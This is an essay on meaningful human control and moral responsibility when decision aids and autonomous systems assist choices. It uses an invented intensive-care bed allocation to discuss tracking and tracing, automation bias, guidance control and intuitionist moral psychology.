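# Meaningful human control and moral responsibility when autonomous systems assist decisions

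## Moral responsibility and decisions made with a machine's help

People have meaningful human control over a system when their control is good enough to make them morally responsible for what the system does. Campaigners coined the phrase in 2013 in a dispute about weapons, and engineers, lawyers and ethicists now apply it to hospitals, cars and government offices, wherever a machine recommends, filters or carries out decisions that matter morally. Legislators and professional bodies commonly require that a human stay in charge of such decisions and answer for them. Whether a person who is formally in charge can answer for them is partly a philosophical question about what responsibility requires, and partly a psychological question about how people reach moral judgements and how a machine's help affects that process.

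In an invented case, a duty doctor at four in the morning has one intensive-care bed left and two patients who need it, a man of 45 with sepsis and a woman of 70 with pneumonia. The hospital uses a decision aid, a system that recommends, ranks, filters or explains options while a person formally decides. The aid reads both records, estimates each patient's chance of leaving hospital alive if given the bed, and ranks the man first. The doctor agrees with the ranking and gives him the bed. The woman dies on the ward before noon. A week later, a colleague notices that her record still listed heart failure, a diagnosis that a cardiologist had withdrawn two years before, and that the aid would have ranked her first without this entry. A telephone call to the woman's daughter would have revealed the error.

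### Control and knowledge

A person is morally responsible for an act or outcome if they are a proper target of praise or blame for it, whatever anyone feels or says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this from having a duty, as when a doctor "has a responsibility" to her patients, and from causing something. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect has caused it but may well not deserve blame.

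Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility, each necessary and the two together sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes them as a control condition (did the person have enough control or freedom in acting?) and an epistemic condition (did the person understand enough for others to hold her accountable?). Philosophers disagree about how much control is enough, but on most views the doctor had it, because the aid only ranked the patients and nobody would have stopped her from giving the bed to the woman.

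Whether the doctor knew enough to be responsible is harder to settle. The same entry lists four things a person plausibly has to be aware of: what she is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and the alternatives open to her. The doctor knew that she was giving away the last bed, that this mattered a great deal, that the other patient might die, and that she could choose differently. She did not know that the ranking rested on a diagnosis that was no longer valid. Such ignorance normally excuses a person, but most philosophers think it does not excuse her, or not completely, if it is her own fault. Her blame therefore depends largely on why she did not know. The philosopher Holly Smith gave the name "benighting act" to an earlier act or omission by which someone leaves herself ignorant. If the doctor had skipped the training session that explained which parts of the record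 the aid reads, she might be to blame for the allocation because she was to blame for skipping the session.

It is unclear how far back blame can be traced. Michael Zimmerman argued in 1997 that a benighting act, one that leaves a person ignorant later, is blameworthy only on the same terms as any other act. The person must have been aware at the time that she was doing wrong, or be to blame for not being aware. People who skip a training session seldom think they are doing wrong, so the argument may rule out much ordinary blame. One reply is that awareness need not involve conscious thought. The doctor knows that records go out of date, even though it did not cross her mind at four in the morning. If only conscious thoughts counted, people could avoid blame by not thinking about what they were doing, which is hard to accept. The reply matters particularly for decision aids, because a ranking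 on a screen makes it rather easy not to think about what one is doing.

Some philosophers dispute whether control and knowledge are separate conditions for moral responsibility. The orthodox view is that they are, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* name Alfred Mele and Neil Levy among those who treat knowledge as a component of control. Decisions made with a machine's help make this minority view seem more plausible. A doctor with no idea what the aid reads can still press either button, but it would be odd to say that she controls whether the bed goes to the patient who would benefit more.

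### Felt, assigned and legal responsibility

Three other things go by the name of responsibility, and any of them can come apart from the moral kind.

Felt responsibility is how responsible a person reports feeling for her own decision or its outcome, which can differ from how much blame she deserves. A doctor may feel little responsibility because the machine's recommendation matched her judgment, yet still deserve blame. She may also feel responsible for months after a death that she could not reasonably have prevented.

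Assigned responsibility is how much responsibility or blame other people give to someone. The woman's family might place all the blame on the doctor, the only person they met, or all of it on the company that sold the software. They could be mistaken either way, since being blamed does not make a person or company blameworthy.

Legal liability has its own rules. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some forms, such as strict liability, require only fairly simple causal control over events, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A court could therefore order the hospital to pay for the woman's death although nobody there was to blame. The doctor could also deserve some blame for not checking, even if this was not a crime.

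If participants in an experiment say they feel less responsible when a machine advised them, the finding is about felt responsibility. If observers blame an advised doctor less than an unadvised one, the finding is about assigned responsibility. Neither finding settles whether the doctor is in fact less responsible, because that requires an argument about control and knowledge.

### How much the machine does

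The aid in the doctor's case is modest. Engineers have long graded machines by how much they leave to people, and the scale that best fits her case comes from the debate on weapons. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) distinguished five levels, from a human who deliberates about a target before any attack to a program that selects and attacks targets with no human involved. The table matches four arrangements for the bed to the nearest of those levels.

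| What the system does | In the intensive-care unit | Nearest level in Sharkey |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends | It ranks the patients and the doctor assigns the bed | A program lists targets and a human chooses, or it selects one and a human must approve |
| Narrows the options | It hides patients below a survival threshold and the doctor chooses among the rest | A program lists targets and a human chooses |
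| Acts unless vetoed | It reserves the bed for the man and the doctor has five minutes to cancel | A program selects and a human has limited time to veto |
| Acts alone | It assigns the bed and informs the ward | A program selects and attacks without a human |

A decision aid is a system that recommends an option or narrows the options for a person to choose from. An autonomous system can select and carry out actions without a person directing each step, even if someone may veto those actions. The overseer of either kind of system is the person who approves, monitors or can override what it proposes or does.

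Most such gradings derive from a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* applies the scale to hospital systems. At level 5, the machine acts once the user approves; at level 6, the user has a fixed time to veto; and at level 10, the machine acts without informing anyone. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) still takes this approach, sorting AI agents by the role left to the user. The user may be an operator who directs every action or, at a much higher level of autonomy, an approver whom the agent consults only in specified risky situations.

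Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objected that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, when some machines increase both. His example is the surgical robot, which automates a great deal and lets the surgeon cut more precisely than she could by hand. Sheridan himself, with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, had already split the scale in 2000 into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out) that a designer can automate to different degrees. *Algorithms in the court* uses a similar division for judges. Automation at its first stage ranges from a computer that gathers and displays material up to one that filters and prioritises the material without displaying any.

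In the doctor's case, the information stage deserves the most attention. Suppose the hospital removes the ranking but keeps a one-page, software-compiled summary of each patient. She now nominally decides alone. But if the summary says "heart failure" and leaves out the cardiologist's letter, she may well reach the same wrong answer, with less reason to suspect that a machine contributed to it.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

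In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But his ministry's 2011 doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step" from existing practice, and as entirely legal provided that the controlling system could properly assess the principles of the law of war. A month after the minister's promise, Article 36, a British organisation that works to limit harm from weapons, compared the two statements in *Killer Robots* (2013). It objected that the promise excluded very little, because nobody envisages a weapon for which no human sets any parameters at all, and so any weapon could be said to be under some "human control".

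The organisation asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks, and set three minimum requirements. The people who plan and launch an attack must have adequate information about the target area, why any object has been identified as a target, and the weapon's effects. A human must start the attack with a positive action. Those who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the consequences.

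Critics found the word "meaningful" vague. Article 36 (2016) replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until somebody spelled out what the control consists of, and that the word marked a threshold which states still had to define. The reply is fair, although Article 36 thereby concedes that the phrase names a problem and does not solve it. Governments quickly took up the phrase as one still to be defined. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, recorded in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) that many states welcomed the concept at a meeting of experts in May 2014, while the United States kept to its own wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment". UNIDIR also noticed that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether the human was supposed to control the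 weapon, certain of its functions, or each use of it.

The shortened phrase could be applied beyond weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers of technology at Delft, took the principle to be that humans should remain in control of decisions and "thus morally responsible" for them. They meant their theory of such control, whose two conditions are called tracking and tracing, to cover self-driving cars as well as weapons. Other writers have since applied the phrase to surgical robots and to the software public agencies use to screen travellers. But the shortened phrase no longer specifies the unit of control. The law of war already recognises an "attack" as a unit, and commanders have to make legal judgements about each one. Hospitals have no agreed equivalent. Control over the allocation of beds might mean control over tonight's choice between two patients, or over the pattern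 of the aid's rankings across a year, and these require different people with different information.

### Why a person's presence is not enough

People used to ask whether a human was "in the loop", meaning somewhere in the chain between the machine's output and the act. The standard counterexample, from Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), is a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information. The attack cannot happen without her, so she has a kind of causal control. But she has no grounds for deciding whether to press, so she barely meets the knowledge condition.

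Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add less obvious cases in which control falls short. An overseer may influence one part of a process while the morally important part lies elsewhere, as when a doctor can reorder the list but can't see who never reached it. She may also be unable to respond well in the circumstances, or misunderstand what the system can do. They warn that if an institution names someone as the responsible human without giving her the control that responsibility requires, blaming her is unfair, and a criminal court may well refuse to convict. Some writers conclude that nobody is responsible in such cases, which they call a responsibility gap.

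An operator can also be present but lack control because there is too little time to decide. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law writing for the Modern War Institute, imagines a drone that asks its operator to authorise a strike on a vehicle that will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. With three seconds left, the operator, who is informed and conscientious, is still thinking. The drone fires with one second left and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco concludes that attention to the operator comes too late, because designers and planners had already made most of the decision by allowing the drone to fire without an answer.

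Sharkey is concerned about operators who do have time to answer. He argues that people thinking quickly and automatically tend to accept whatever a computer suggests and fail to notice missing evidence. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. He cites an experiment by Mary Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators who only had to approve the computer's choice became significantly less accurate when that choice was wrong. He also warns against ranked lists, because people under pressure tend to take the top item. Sharkey chairs a committee that campaigns against autonomous weapons, and one missile interface is limited evidence for a claim about overseers in general, but his warning closely fits the doctor's situation.

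She is in most respects much better placed than the person at the fire button. She has training, some minutes to think, two patients she can go and look at, and real authority to disagree. A tired doctor without any aid might also have chosen worse. But unlike a doctor deciding unaided, she saw a ranking before she had formed her own view. The ranking may have dulled her unease about leaving the woman on the ward, or led her to stop comparing the two patients before she came to doubt the record. Or it may have done neither, and only confirmed what she would have concluded anyway. Her formal authority is the same in each case, but the way she reached her judgement differs. So to decide whether an assisted person has the control that responsibility requires, one must first ask whether the help leaves intact the feeling and reasoning by which people judge.

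## What it takes for human control to be meaningful

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave an influential account of the control that moral responsibility requires in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Their account was about ordinary actions that involve no machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their theory of meaningful human control on it, and their theory shares some of its difficulties.

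### Guidance control

Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, distinguishes two kinds of control. Someone has regulative control over an action if she could have chosen and done otherwise. She has guidance control if the action comes from a process that responds to reasons and is her own. Fischer holds that responsibility requires only guidance control. He relies on thought experiments that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969, in which a man does something for his own reasons, but a hidden device would have made him do it if he had wavered. He could not have done otherwise, but he still seems responsible because the device never affected him. William Rowe objected that the man still has a small alternative, because he could have refrained from willing the act himself. Fischer replies that such a slight alternative can hardly be what makes him responsible.

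If Fischer is right, an overseer's power to override a machine matters less than it seems. A cancel button gives the duty doctor an alternative, and so regulative control. Whether she has guidance control depends on the process that actually produces her decision. That process responds to reasons if she looks at both patients and weighs what she finds, but it may not if she habitually accepts whichever name is listed first, even though she is capable of weighing reasons and could have pressed the button.

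Fischer and Ravizza call such a process a mechanism and require it to be "moderately reasons-responsive". Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the definition, which is stricter about recognising reasons than about acting on them:

- The process must be regularly receptive to reasons, including some moral ones. There must be possible situations in which the person has sufficient reason to act differently, the same kind of process is at work, and she recognises the reason. These situations must also form an understandable pattern.
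- The process must be at least weakly reactive to reasons. There must be at least one possible situation in which she recognises a sufficient reason to act differently and does so for that reason.

Their example of a missing pattern is someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. She would have seen that $5 million was too much to pay, but not that $6 million was. Unless she can explain this, they say, she is not responsible for buying the ticket.

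The account explains several familiar excuses: drugs taken through no fault of one's own, direct manipulation of the brain, a serious brain lesion, addiction, phobia and coercive threats. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help and agrees that he ought to go, but finds it extremely hard to leave the house. He recognises the reason but cannot act on it. The theory's test, however, requires only that he act on a reason in at least one possible situation. If he would run out of the house in a fire, he passes, and so seems to have no excuse under the theory. Fischer and Ravizza made the test this easy because they thought the ability to act on reasons was "all of a piece", so that anyone who can act on one sufficient reason can act on any. Commentators have widely criticised that claim, and the agoraphobic case suggests that someone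 may be able to act on one sufficient reason but not another.

Todd and Tognazzini's own objection is about recognising reasons. A man called Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but not yours. The process behind his action passes both tests, since nobody's receptivity is perfect, yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he was unable to recognise. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that so odd a pattern does not count as understandable. But then Tony would also escape blame for slapping people whose pain he does recognise as a reason. The same problem arises for someone who cannot recognise a whole type of reason, as some philosophers think is true of people with psychopathy. Todd and Tognazzini finally consider also requiring that the person be able to recognise the reason that actually applies.

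This addition matters for decision aids. A doctor may be very good at spotting outdated diagnoses in ordinary notes but unable to spot this one, because the summary on her screen gives neither its date nor its source. Her training and experience show that she is receptive to such reasons in general, but not that she could have recognised the reason in this case.

The process must also be the person's own. In Fischer's view, a person makes it her own by "taking responsibility" for it. This means coming to believe, usually while growing up, that her choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for the effects. These beliefs must rest on suitable evidence. Victims of brainwashing or subliminal persuasion may respond to reasons, but they have grounds to disown the process by which they do so.

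A person can also take responsibility for a process outside her own mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin. Others may hold her to account for the outcome, and she cannot blame the coin. A doctor who makes it her policy to follow a decision aid's ranking is in a similar position, but she may not know how the aid behaves as well as everyone knows how a coin does. She can take responsibility for relying on the aid only to the extent that she has this knowledge.

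### Tracking

Fischer and Ravizza wrote mainly about processes inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to machines. If a doctor decides with the help of a software aid, the aid is part of the process that leads to her action, so the system consists of the doctor, the software and the screen between them. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, also includes the surrounding rules and institutions. Such a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, tracking and tracing, which correspond to reasons-responsiveness and ownership.

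Tracking requires that the system's behaviour vary with the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you watch Roger Federer serve for the match against Rafael Nadal in a Wimbledon final, and switch off believing that he has won. In fact rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final, which Federer also won. After the rain he does go on to win. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but you did not know, because you would have believed the same had he lost. Knowledge, on Nozick's view, has to vary with the truth. If someone uses a method M to find out whether P is true, two conditionals must hold:

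1. If P were false and she used M, M would not indicate that P is true.
2. If P were true and she used M, M would indicate that P is true.

In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's military example, P stands for "children are present at the target." In the hospital case, let P stand for "the woman has heart failure" and M for the aid's reading of her record. If she had heart failure, the aid would register it, so conditional 2 holds. She does not have it, but the aid registers it anyway, so conditional 1 fails.

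The word "would" makes this more demanding than a good record of past answers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It sorts new pictures correctly, but it does so by responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. To track wolves, it would have to give the right answer against snow, grass and many other backgrounds. Probabilistic methods can still qualify if they are reliable enough for the purpose, but somebody has to decide how reliable that is.

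A system can get the facts right and still fail to track the moral reasons for a decision. Suppose the man has an 80% chance of surviving with the bed and 60% without it, while the woman has 70% with it and 20% without. The aid ranks patients by their chance of survival if given the bed, so it puts the man first. But the bed raises his chance by 20 percentage points and hers by 50, so giving it to her leads to 1.3 expected survivors (0.6 + 0.7), compared with 1 if he gets it (0.8 + 0.2). If the doctor wants to save as many lives as she can, the aid's ranking doesn't track her reason, even if the patients' records are perfect.

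Wood (2026), writing in *Ethics and Information Technology*, denies that control requires tracking. His example is his office thermostat, which keeps the room at 72°F. If a colleague whose medical condition makes the cold dangerous is coming to a meeting, Wood has a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat cannot respond to that reason. He still controls the thermostat, and if he forgets his colleague, he has been careless with something under his control. The objection works if the device itself has to respond to moral reasons, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest when they fault autonomous weapons for being unable to follow legal reasoning about necessity and proportionality. The objection is weaker if the system includes Wood, who can respond to the visit by changing the setting. Tracking is more plausible as a test of the person and the device together, over the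 whole time the person can adjust the device.

### Whose reasons count

The definition of tracking requires a system to follow human reasons but does not specify whose. A self-driving car can be under meaningful human control even if it keeps to the speed limit when its driver wants to speed, because it follows the reasons of the legislators who wrote the traffic rules. A system under meaningful human control can also serve bad ends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. In their view, the weapon tracks her bad reasons, and she is plainly culpable.

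In 2022, the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp pointed out that "reasons" here could mean motivating reasons, which are the reasons for which someone acts, or normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. The doctor believes the woman has heart failure, so she has a motivating reason to pass the woman over, but no normative reason, because the diagnosis is wrong. An aid that matched the doctor's belief would track her motivating reasons and still send the bed to the wrong patient. Veluwenkamp concludes that systems should track normative reasons. He points out that Fischer and Ravizza's theory needs them too. An addict acts on motivating reasons every time he takes the drug, and he is excused because he cannot act on the good reasons for stopping.

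The proposal has awkward results of its own. Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he intends to gamble away his child's college fund. He has no good reason for the trip, but it is far from clear that the car should refuse. The unlawful commander is another difficulty, because if only normative reasons count, her weapon fails the tracking condition even though she controls the attack as fully as anyone could.

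Veluwenkamp also noticed that normative reasons may not belong to anyone in particular. If the doctor should save the patient who would benefit more simply because that does the most good, as a utilitarian would say, then the hospital's director and the software's designer have the same reason. We therefore cannot work out which of them is responsible for what the aid does from the fact that it tracks this reason. He would instead use the tracing condition to identify the responsible person. This seems the best available answer, but it means that tracking measures how well a system serves good reasons, which is worth knowing but is not quite the same as whether anyone controls it.

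### When reasons do not settle the choice

Kozlovski raises a different problem for tracking, which he calls reasons underdetermination. Sometimes the reasons for two options don't make either one better, but don't make them equally good either. His example, from Joseph Raz, is a choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law should settle the choice, but for most people it would not.

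Allocating a bed can be like this. Suppose the hospital corrects the record and finds that the bed would help both patients about equally. The man has young children and more years ahead of him. The woman has waited longer and is the only carer for a disabled husband. A reasonable doctor could choose either. The aid still has to rank one of them first, and a score of 0.52 against 0.50 looks like a real difference between their claims when it may only reflect weights that a designer had to make up.

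Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio try to order conflicting reasons on a scale from proximal ones, such as a driver's wish to steer by hand now, to distal ones, such as her plan to get home safely. They suggest that a car act on a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. The car would therefore let her steer, but take over again if she failed to slow down for an obstruction. Kozlovski replies that such a scale cannot help where reasons have no common measure. A computer could calculate the correct punishment for a group of mutinous soldiers, but only by giving justice, deterrence and reconciliation numerical weights that they do not have.

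The damage to tracking is limited, because a system might still count as tracking reasons if it never recommends an option that the reasons rule out, and here they rule out neither patient. Kozlovski allows that this may be enough for blame, which depends mainly on whether a decision rests on plainly bad reasons. But the doctor needs more than this to answer for her choice. If the woman's family asks why the man got the bed, "he is younger" gives a reason for choosing him but does not explain why it prevailed over the reasons for choosing her.

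The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that people facing a hard choice can commit themselves to one option and thereby give themselves a reason to choose it. But if the aid has already ranked the patients, the doctor may not notice that there is a commitment to make. Designers could have the aid flag close cases and leave them unranked. Kozlovski worries that this would severely limit an aid's usefulness if such cases are common. In intensive care that limitation may be acceptable, because the doctor would still have the estimates.

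### Tracing

When someone has lost control, we can trace blame to an earlier choice, just as we can when someone is ignorant. A drunk driver may be unable to respond to reasons when he crashes, but he was sober when he chose to drink and knew he would be driving. If someone had slipped a drug into his tea, that person would be to blame instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases with several people and a machine.

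The main example is a pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system. In a split-second emergency she should normally defer to it, although she can override it. She has no time then to check whether it works properly, so before the flight she must establish, or get others to establish, that the equipment will let her do what she ought to do. If she neglects this and is then stuck with a system that will not let her avoid a collision, she may be responsible for the crash. But she has to rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, and if one of them failed in their duty, that person may be responsible. Designers must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

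The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame or praise them for those effects. It is not enough for one person to have the technical knowledge and another to accept the responsibility. In an example from the same paper, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that they will answer for it but overestimate what it can do.

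Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite six matters listed by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, as a guide to what a commander would have to know. The table pairs them with their hospital counterparts.

| What a general must consider before using an autonomous weapon | Counterpart for the aid |
|---|---|
| Its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with human-operated weapons, and whether civilians may be present | How accurate its rankings are compared with doctors' own, and which patients its errors harm |
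| Whether it can comply with the law of war in this particular place | Whether its rankings comply with the law and the hospital's rules on allocating beds |
| Whether the mission may require closer human supervision | Which cases require a second opinion |
| Whether the general or staff can deactivate it at once | Whether the doctor can set the ranking aside without delay |
| How robust the software is, and whether an enemy could tamper with it | Whether outdated or false entries can get into the records it reads |
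| How well trained its operators are | How well trained the doctors on duty are |

A doctor at four in the morning cannot investigate most of this, but the hospital's medical director can. This suggests that the person to whom a decision is traced will often not be the one who makes the final choice. Kozlovski observes that the theory leaves open whether this person must know only how the system usually behaves or also how it works inside. Saxon's list suggests that knowing the system's behaviour and limits provides much of the understanding needed. Santoni de Sio has since written that explainable algorithms are neither necessary nor sufficient for closing gaps in responsibility.

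It is less clear whether the traced person must also feel responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a system may escape meaningful human control if commanders do not perceive its actions as their own, however strict their legal duties. Feeling responsible would then be part of what makes someone really responsible, and an overseer could escape blame by not caring. The words "in a position to understand" prevent this. The doctor meets the requirement if she could easily have realised that she would answer for the allocation, whatever she feels. If her training was so poor that she could not have realised it, the fault probably lies with whoever put her in that role.

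### Three versions of the night

In a first version, both conditions hold. The hospital's ethics committee has decided that a bed should go to the patient whose chance of survival it raises most, and the aid ranks patients by that difference. It uses the specialists' letters as well as the list of diagnoses. The woman's estimate correctly reflects that she does not have heart failure, and it would change if she did. If the committee changed its rule, the ranking would change too. So the aid tracks both the facts and the committee's reasons. The medical director knows which patients the aid handles badly and that families may fairly blame her for its mistakes. The doctor has practised with the aid, knows what information it uses and regards the decision as hers. She gives the woman the bed. If an unforeseeable laboratory error had misled them all, the system would still have been under control,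 since control does not guarantee a good outcome.

In a second version, tracking fails. The aid reads only the list of diagnoses. The director knows that withdrawn diagnoses stay on the list and that she will answer for the aid, but she puts off the repair and does not warn the doctors. The tracing condition holds, but the woman is denied the bed because of an illness she does not have. Since both conditions are necessary, the system is not under meaningful human control. The director still seems blameworthy, much as the drunk driver is for a crash he could no longer prevent, so a lack of meaningful control does not prove that nobody is responsible. The doctors could also have made up for the fault by routinely telephoning relatives before such decisions. The doctors and the aid together would then detect withdrawn diagnoses that the aid alone would miss.

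In a third version, tracing fails. The aid works as well as in the first version for patients like these two. The supplier's engineers know that it is unreliable for people with a rare blood disorder, but they keep the test results confidential and assume that doctors will catch its mistakes. The director and the doctors accept responsibility for the aid and believe that it is reliable for everyone. Tonight the ranking is right and the woman gets the bed, but nobody who accepts responsibility for the aid knows when to distrust it. A patient with the disorder will eventually arrive, and what happens then may fall into a responsibility gap.

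### Control set in advance

None of these versions requires a human to approve the machine's output at the last moment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that control has to be close in time to its effects. Wood agrees, and argues that defining meaningful human control as directing each individual attack, as campaigners have proposed, would make it "a ban in disguise", because it would forbid even defences against missiles, which often have to act without waiting for a person. In his view, people can control a weapon by setting beforehand the limits within which it fires. If an anti-tank weapon cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer, its users can keep it away from farms and building sites, or deploy it at night when no farmer is likely to be out.

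Wood then distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out what a person has decided, from "will-offloading" systems, which people let decide for them. Decision aids are his typical case of offloading, because the machine gives its answer before the person starts thinking. He grants that design and training can prevent this. If he is right, a machine that assigns beds by itself, under a rule the director chose and understood, might be under better human control than an aid whose rankings a tired doctor approves. This would be a problem for any law that treats a person's final approval as the mark of control.

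The argument is limited because Wood assumes competent users acting in good faith and excludes machines that keep learning in use. Limits set in advance also cover only what the planners foresaw. A director who had never heard of a withdrawn diagnosis would not have provided for one, whereas a doctor at the bedside might have noticed that the woman did not look like someone with heart failure. Whether aids lead people to hand over their judgement needs to be tested by experiment.

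Official language has changed in a way that favors Wood's position. He reports that the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". In its draft text, the group asks that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using it, which is close to the tracing condition.

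Engineers need more concrete guidance than either condition provides. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, proposed four properties for designers to aim at. A system should have explicit boundaries that mark the morally significant situations in which it may operate. The people and the software should have compatible models of the task and of each other. A person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system. The software's actions should be explicitly linked to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. The team developed these properties through discussion across several disciplines and illustrated them with self-driving cars and hiring software, so they still need testing.

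### What control asks of a person

Whoever is to control a decision in this sense, with or without a machine, has to do five things:

1. Notice moral reasons. The doctor must be able to see that the woman's chances matter and that a doubtful diagnosis is a reason to stop and check, even when nothing on the screen draws attention to it.
2. Weigh them. Fischer and Ravizza require people to recognise when a reason is sufficient, which takes comparison with the reasons on the other side. Where the comparison settles nothing, she has to see that too, and commit herself.
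3. Act on them. If she concludes that the ranking is wrong, she must be able to go against it, tired and pressed for time as she is.
4. Know the system. She needs to understand what the aid reads, what it estimates and where it tends to fail, or to rely with good reason on someone who does.
5. Own the decision. She must be able to see the allocation as something she did, for which others may fairly hold her to account.

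Several people can share this work, although the tracing condition requires that at least one of them both understand the system and accept responsibility for what it does. A machine could help or hinder any of the five, depending on how people actually notice and weigh moral reasons and how much of this they do by feeling.

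## What emotion contributes to moral judgement

In the second half of the twentieth century, most moral psychologists thought that people reach moral judgements by reasoning. Lawrence Kohlberg, the most influential of them, asked people whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and graded how sophisticated their arguments were. He accepted that feelings such as sympathy affect moral decisions, but held that people make the decisions themselves by thinking. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argued that people usually judge first and look for reasons afterwards.

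### Judgement first, reasons afterwards

In his social intuitionist model, Haidt defines a moral intuition as a moral judgement that appears suddenly in the mind, with a feeling of approval or disapproval and no awareness of having weighed evidence. Moral reasoning is slower and takes effort, and the person is conscious of at least some of its steps. Haidt stresses that intuition is also a kind of thought, so this distinction is not the same as the one between emotion and thought. Evidence that a judgement is intuitive therefore doesn't by itself show that it is emotional.

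The model has six links, and the duty doctor with one bed and two patients could go through any of them:

1. An event triggers an intuition, and a judgement appears with it. The doctor sees the woman fighting for breath and feels at once that it would be wrong to leave her on the ward.
2. She then looks for arguments that support this judgement, such as the fact that the woman has waited longer.
3. She puts the arguments to a consultant on the telephone. If they succeed, Haidt thinks, it is because they give the consultant a new intuition, perhaps by making him picture the woman, and not because the logic compels him.
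4. A nurse whom she trusts says that the man should have the bed. The doctor begins to feel the same, although the nurse has given no argument.
5. She compares the patients' chances and reasons her way to a conclusion that overrides her first intuition.
6. She imagines being the man's wife, and a second intuition appears that conflicts with the first.

Haidt regards the first four links as the core of the model and expects the fifth and sixth to be uncommon. He thinks people use reasoning to override an intuition mainly when it is weak and they have attention to spare, and that a strong intuition may persist even when they state a different verdict. He compares people who reason to lawyers building a case, whereas Kohlberg's tradition compared them to judges. But he thinks reasoning does influence judgement, mostly through conversation. If he is right, a doctor who decides alone has nobody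 to argue with and so lacks the best check on her intuitions.

Haidt offered his social intuitionist model as a proposal. Psychologists had good evidence for each link in the model in some kinds of judgement, such as first impressions of strangers, but not always in moral judgement. The model describes how people judge without recommending that they judge that way. Haidt cites work showing that people who follow their moral intuitions often do damage in public policy.

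Some of Haidt's evidence came from interviews in Brazil and the United States about acts that were offensive but harmless, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. People's answers about whether watching the act would bother them predicted their moral judgements better than their beliefs about whether it caused harm. Haidt criticises other researchers for concluding from a correlation that beliefs about harm cause moral judgements, but the same criticism applies to his own finding about feelings.

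### Judging without being able to say why

The best-known evidence for the model comes from *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), which reports interviews with about thirty students at the University of Virginia. The students heard a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer then rebutted each reason the students gave for condemning the pair. The students also discussed a story about cannibalism and, for comparison, the Heinz dilemma. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* recounts that they were also asked to drink juice into which the experimenter had dipped a sterilised cockroach, and to sign away their souls after death.

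At first, 20% of the students thought what Julie and Mark did was all right. By the end 32% did, so about two thirds still condemned it after losing the argument. Twenty-three students said at some point that they thought it was wrong but could not explain why, while only two said this about Heinz. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding. Haidt took it to suggest that the students' reasons had not produced their judgements.

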